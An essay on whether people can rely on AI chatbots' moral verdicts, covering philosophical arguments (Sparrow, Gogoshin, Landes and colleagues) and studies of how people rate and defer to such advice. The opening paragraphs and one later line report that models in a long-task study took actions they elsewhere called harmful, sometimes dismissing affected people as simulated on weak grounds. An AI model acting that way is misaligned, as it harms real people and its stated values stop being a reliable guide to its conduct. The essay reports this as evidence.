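However, the institute's finding is not quite a conflict between a moral verdict and an act, because "This would harm real people" is a descriptive claim, and the models weren't always working from the same view of the facts in both settings. During the task, they often reasoned that the people involved were simulated, sometimes on very poor grounds. That could be an honest mistake or a rationalisation. A rationalisation might even count slightly in the defender's favour, because nobody needs to excuse an act unless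 something counts against it. But in many runs the models didn't mention the possibility of harm at all in their written reasoning.

People also overlook harm when they are busy. In 1973, the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to give a short talk, on a route that took them past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had plenty of time, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan. If asked, they would surely have said that one should help such a man, and nobody infers from their behaviour that they had no moral views.

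Darley and Batson noticed that some of the students who hadn't stopped seemed anxious when they arrived, which suggests that they felt some conflict. A model's written reasoning might show something similar, but a model can also express regret because people write that way in such situations. In a more informative experiment, researchers would ask a model for its verdict during a task, just before it acts, and compare its conduct with that of a model that had answered an unrelated question at the same point. If giving the verdict made the model stop more often, that would be some evidence that its verdicts influence its conduct. If it called the act wrong and then carried on just as often, a defender would have to argue that it was like the amoralist.

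## Whether anyone may rely on a machine's moral verdict

Suppose a chatbot gives a woman the right advice about a wedding, and she has good grounds to think it is right. Some philosophers would still object if she simply followed it. They think it is a mistake to settle a moral question by taking someone's word for it, even when the answer is true. Some add that a machine's word should carry less weight than a person's.

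### Adam, Brian and Charles

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) compares three men who need help with a decision. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam tells the doctors not to go further, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and doesn't want him to die, but Zack is a philosopher who spent much of his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number. A friend tells Adam about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. Adam describes the case, does what the app recommends, and sleeps well that night.

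Brian wants to know what it would cost to pay off a mortgage. He struggles with compound interest, so he uses a calculator app that an accountant recommends. Charles's car makes a funny noise and sometimes won't start. He takes it to a garage that a friend trusts and follows the mechanic's advice without thinking further.

Sparrow expects readers to find nothing wrong with what Brian and Charles do, but to find Adam foolish and shallow. He thinks moral questions have right and wrong answers, since otherwise Adam would have nothing to agonise over, but he follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in arguing that a moral question belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum doesn't. Anyone who understands compound interest could do the calculation for Brian. If the app was wrong, Brian could tell himself that he had relied on the best information available. Adam can't hand over his decision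 like that. If he later thinks he should have kept his father alive, he will feel remorse about what he did, not about what the app recommended.

It is hard to tell how much the machine matters in Adam's case, because he also doesn't ask for reasons, doesn't think about the answer, and feels no unease afterwards. If he had phoned the panel of ethicists, written down "stop treatment" and slept just as well, he would seem equally shallow. If he had spent the night using the app to think through what his father would have wanted, and then made up his own mind, he would seem much less shallow. The case is good evidence that people should think hard about such decisions, but weaker evidence that they shouldn't use a machine while doing so.

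Practical decisions can also have a moral side. If the noise in Charles's car comes from the brakes, ignoring it could kill a cyclist. Sparrow accepts this and says that the moral responsibility stays with Charles. Charles can still rely on the engineer to tell him how likely the brakes are to fail, but the engineer's training doesn't cover how much risk to cyclists Charles may accept.

### The life behind the advice

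Sparrow thinks Adam can seek help with his decision. The doctors can tell him what his father's life would be like, and anyone can explain utilitarianism to him. But Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar choice. Gaita distinguishes people who have something to say on a subject from people who don't, even when both use the same words. Sparrow notes that the same sentiment can be profound coming from an admirable person and banal on a tea towel. If a woman who once agreed to turn off her mother's ventilator tells Adam, "You'll have to live with it either way," she tells him more than a student who read the sentence somewhere. Her past gives her words weight, and her face and voice show how seriously she means them.

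Sparrow thinks a machine can't have moral authority because it has no life that could show it understands what is at stake, and no face or body that could express seriousness. He also thinks it can't feel remorse. For a machine to feel remorse, it would have to make sense to say that guilt had blighted its life, or that people should pity it for having done wrong, and he struggles to imagine this ever being true.

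The point about remorse mainly supports his claim that machines can't act ethically, since no decision could belong to a machine in the way that Adam's belongs to Adam. It also matters for advice, because people who would feel terrible about giving bad advice have a reason to be careful. But an adviser could have other reasons to be careful, and a developer can test how careful a machine's advice is.

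If good advice must come from someone with a life and a face, people may also have to give up a lot of advice that they ordinarily accept. Sparrow says that a machine, like a book, can at most supply information and theory, and that neither can give the guidance that people can. This is hard to believe of every book. Suppose Adam, in a hospital waiting room, reads a memoir by a man who kept his wife alive for nine years and came to regret it. Adam never sees the author's face, but the book may help him more than anything his friends tell him. Sparrow could answer that the memoir does come from someone's life. That seems right, and it explains why Adam would feel cheated if he learnt that the author had never been married. He would be cheated in the same way if a chatbot printed "When I lost my own father".

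Other advice doesn't depend on who gives it. Suppose a stranger on an internet forum asks Adam whether he is confusing his father's published theory with his father's wishes. It's a good question because Zack often put his own family first, whatever he wrote. Once Adam is considering it, it doesn't matter whether it came from a priest, a teenager or a program. Gogoshin (2023) makes a similar point about the tea towel in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*. Someone could read a moral message on one without knowing who put it there, think it over, and decide to apply it to their own relationships.

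Sparrow's argument therefore works best against relying on a machine to tell us what it's like to make such a choice. It doesn't show that Adam should ignore a good reason because a machine produced it. Sparrow also complains that impersonal advice often fails to move people. This is probably true of a lecture on expected utility but less obviously true of the stranger's question.

#### Gogoshin's version of the case

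Gogoshin also rewrites the life-support story. In this version, an AI called Hal has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is running out, and he considers tossing a coin. He would rather ask whoever knew his father best, but that is Adam himself, so he turns to Hal, which knows Adam best. He lets Hal work out what he should do, given his own values and his father's. He accepts that there is no perfect answer and that he alone is responsible for the outcome. Gogoshin doesn't think this case inspires moral criticism.

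Hal is useful because it can tell Adam about himself, which may be all he needs if he is a decent man who is too exhausted to think. But if Adam has always resented his father, an accurate prediction would bring that resentment into the decision, and he might mistake the prediction for advice. Predicting a choice doesn't justify it, a problem Talat and colleagues also found with Delphi. Gogoshin accepts that the story doesn't show an AI can be a moral expert.

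Gogoshin replies that remorse may be part of how humans notice wrongs and come to care about them, without being the only possible way. Gogoshin adds that most wrongdoing comes from selfishness, weak will or inattention, not from ignorance of what is right, and that machines may be better than people at following their own advice. The evidence on the last point is mixed at best, since the UK AI Security Institute found that during long tasks models did things they elsewhere said would harm people.

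### What moral deference loses

Adam's use of the app is an extreme case of *moral deference*, which means accepting a moral claim because of who or what says it, without seeing the reasons for oneself. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain the alternative with an example. If Rahij tells Sonja that it's raining, her knowledge depends on his being trustworthy, but if he points at the window and she sees the rain, she doesn't have to rely on his word.

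Nobody minds if Sonja defers about the weather. Philosophers have given several reasons for thinking that deferring about morality has a cost even when the claim is true, and Landes and colleagues bring some of them together:

- Alison Hills argues that deference can pass on knowledge but not understanding. Someone who knows only that it's wrong to steal from a friend may have no idea what to do when a friend overpays her by mistake. She also can't explain her decision to anyone.
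- Robert Howell argues that virtue takes practice. A man who becomes a vegan only because a philosopher friend says he should may be doing the right thing, but not because he cares about animals.
- Iskra Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to think about moral questions. Those who only defer benefit from other people's thinking without contributing any, and they won't notice when an authority is mistaken.

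Fileva's argument is especially strong for a popular chatbot, because its mistakes reach many people at once. If those people have all stopped thinking about the moral question, there may be nobody to correct the chatbot.

The drawbacks that Hills and Howell describe mainly affect the person who defers. Suppose a landlord plans to evict an elderly tenant in January, but drops the plan because a chatbot tells him it would be wrong, though he doesn't see why. He has missed a chance to become a better man, but the tenant keeps her home, and she would hardly want him to risk getting it wrong by working it out himself. Landes and colleagues set this kind of benefit aside because they are asking whether advice improves people's motives, not whether it leads to right action, but anyone deciding whether to rely on a verdict should care about both.

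It can also be sensible to defer when you have reason to distrust your own judgement. The woman may know that she has been furious with her brother for a month and that anything she decides about his wedding will probably be unfair to him. An aunt whose judgement she respects could decide better. To defer to a chatbot in the same way, she would need reason to think its verdicts are better than her own. The epistemological objection is that she has no such reason.

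#### Machines that offer reasons

Landes and colleagues think designers can avoid most of the loss. An "authority machine" would tell a user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An "inspiration machine" would ask her why she might choose the pizza, or name the principle behind her answers, and leave the decision to her. They favour designs that use Socratic questioning. They are doubtful about assistants that work from the user's ranking of values, as Hal more or less does, because such assistants give her no reason to question that ranking.

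A user doesn't have to trust an inspiration machine. In another of their examples, Rahij makes his usual joke that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her paper, and this time it makes her think back and find a real mistake. Her discovery doesn't depend on Rahij knowing anything about the mistake. Similarly, a chatbot with unreliable verdicts could still draw someone's attention to a consideration she had missed. The epistemological objection has much less force against this use, because nobody is treating the verdict as evidence.

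Offering reasons isn't always enough, because the user also has to think about them, which is tiring. Landes and colleagues recognise that a machine must seem serious enough to be worth that effort, but not so authoritative that people just obey it. The system also affects which reasons the user considers. If it gives the woman four good reasons to go to the wedding and none to stay away, she may understand all four perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

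### How people rate the advice

People tend to like moral advice from AI when they read it. Danica Dillion and colleagues published two studies of this in 2025. In one, 501 American adults rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than other people's. In the other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas from the New York Times column The Ethicist as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

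In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that people's ratings of advice are a poor measure of moral expertise. Raters who read quickly may reject an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time, and there's no reason to consider their average opinion more reliable than his. The objection to Delphi was similar, except that people voted on the act instead of the advice. The ratings are good evidence of what people find convincing, but convincing advice can be wrong. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that in one set of experiments, models favoured inaction even more strongly than people do and showed a bias between "yes" and "no" that people didn't have.

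People may prefer a machine's moral evaluations partly because of their style. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. The adults rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by people. But the human evaluations came from undergraduates, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style.

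Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed some of these problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model for its style, used dilemmas published after the model's release, and included academics and clergy among the 187 people in their pilot study. Participants rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful, and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time when they saw both. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

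In their main study, 642 people considered dilemmas from the column under one of three conditions. Those who saw only the dilemma said they would rather have advice from an AI than from a human expert in 27.4% of cases. Those who read both pieces of advice judged the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases when the sources were labelled and 53.7% when they were not. The increase from 27.4% is hard to interpret because Meincke and colleagues asked the first group a different question. It is clearer that labelling the sources reduced the AI's share, by about 7 percentage points.

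### Whether people weigh the reasons

A high rating for moral advice doesn't show whether someone thought about the advice or just accepted it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to find out which in three British studies, using advice that GPT-4o wrote. In a typical dilemma, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online.

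In one study, 189 people read advice that favoured either a selfish option or a generous one. A label attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or Frederick Shields, supposedly a philosophy PhD. The direction of the advice shifted people's answers by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The label made no significant difference, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In another study, 490 people first asked their own questions of a system that gave either sensible or useless advice. When someone asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People trusted this version much less, but its later advice about the dilemma persuaded them about as much as the same advice from the sensible version. Selfish advice swayed people more than generous advice.

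The last study had 663 participants and tested the reasons themselves. The advice was always to take the selfish option, and only the text after the recommendation varied.

| Text after the recommendation | Example | Average shift towards the selfish option |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education | about 10 points |
| No reasons | A neutral restatement of the situation | 6.9 points |
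| Absurd reasons | A laptop sold for only $200 might feel unappreciated | −6.9 points |

(The figure for sensible reasons follows from the average that Landes and colleagues report for the first two groups together.) Absurd reasons pushed people in the opposite direction, but sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than giving no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. A study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, which used a single life-or-death dilemma, also found that adding a justification didn't make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive.

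This is worrying for anyone who hopes machines will make people think by giving them reasons. But the evidence for deference is weaker than it looks. The gap of about 3 points between giving sensible reasons and giving none may be real but too small for the study to detect. More importantly, the version without reasons still reminded people that the other buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main reason to sell to that buyer. Some participants may have weighed that reason for themselves. A better test would use reasons that few people would think of on their own.

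### Recognising a machine's verdict

People can decide how far to trust a machine's moral advice only if they know that a machine produced it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) tested whether people can tell. They collected answers with short justifications to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models. Another 230 people then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They received a small payment for each correct guess.

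Participants trying to spot the models' answers guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the newer one, where chance is 50%. Long answers, correct spelling and a lack of first-person pronouns tended to make the models easier to detect. When Garcia and colleagues used a model to shorten one set of answers and add typing errors, detection fell, and it dropped below 60% for dilemmas in which the reader would have to harm someone personally. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's chatbots, but they show how much detection can depend on features unrelated to the quality of the moral reasoning.

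In the same kind of dilemma, such as the footbridge case, participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with people's. Yet overall they agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI. Garcia and colleagues call this a bias against AI. The disagreement may also have come first, since someone who finds an answer repugnant may conclude that a machine wrote it. The labelling experiment by Meincke and colleagues avoids this problem and also found some prejudice against AI.

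Sparrow thinks the source of moral advice matters deeply. People seem to agree when researchers ask whom they trust, but they change their minds about the laptop anyway. Sparrow could fairly reply that this finding only describes what people do, and that they may be making Adam's mistake on a smaller scale.

### Who answers for the verdict

When advice turns out badly, people usually want someone to answer for it. Talat and colleagues argue that systems like Delphi make it hard to say who that is. A crowdworker who writes that it's rude to run the blender at 5am has made a moral judgement, and in principle somebody could ask her to defend it. Delphi then reuses her judgement, along with many others, to produce verdicts on cases that she never considered. She has no control over these verdicts and probably never hears of them. The argument goes roughly like this:

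1. Someone should be answerable for any moral verdict that affects people.
2. The annotators aren't answerable for a new verdict, because they didn't make it.
3. The model isn't answerable, because only agents can be.
4. The developers present the verdict as common sense, not as a position of their own.
5. So it's unclear who, if anyone, answers for it.

Talat and colleagues worry most about systems that contain a hidden moral predictor. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions. But suppose a bank's software rejects a loan partly because a component like Delphi has classed its purpose as "irresponsible". The applicant may never learn of that verdict, so she can't argue that it was wrong.

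An obvious reply is that developers and users can be held responsible, whoever's opinions the system has absorbed, just as a newspaper can be held responsible for an anonymous letter it chose to print. Even Sparrow, who thinks moral machines are impossible, says that an AI system's designers, its users, or both will be responsible for whatever it does, including in situations they couldn't foresee. He thinks this can be a strong reason not to use one when the moral stakes are high. Adam remains responsible for the decision about his father whatever app he consults. Talat and colleagues could accept most of this, because they mainly claim that the design obscures who is responsible, not that nobody could be.

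The reply works better for the consequences of a verdict than for the verdict itself. If the woman skips the wedding on a chatbot's advice and her brother never speaks to her again, a court or regulator might be able to make the developer explain how it tested the chatbot, or pay compensation. But nobody at the company considered her case, and they may be unable to tell her why the chatbot gave that advice. If her aunt had given it, the woman could ask her to defend it, and the aunt might admit she was wrong and apologise. A developer can take responsibility for releasing a system that gives moral advice without being able to answer for each piece of advice as the aunt could.

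An early system called MedEthEx had less of this problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a single medical ethicist trained it by judging cases, such as a patient refusing treatment, and rating how strongly four moral duties applied in each. The program looked for a rule that explained all her judgements. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it approximated what one ethicist would advise. That is a serious limitation when ethicists disagree, but it also means that a doctor who doubted a recommendation could ask her whether she stood by it. Delphi drew on many more people, none of whom could answer that question. A chatbot trained on a published document falls in between, since its developer can at least defend or withdraw a principle.

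Responsibility can also get lost when developers and users each leave it to the other. The warning on Delphi's website left responsibility with anyone who used its outputs as advice. That is fairly reasonable when the user is an adult asking about the blender, but it would be much less reasonable for a company that sold Adam's app to hospitals for use with frightened relatives. A hospital using the app could require a named doctor to review each recommendation, with the power to reject it and a duty to explain her advice to the family. She couldn't do this by deferring to the app, because she would need reasons she could defend as her own.
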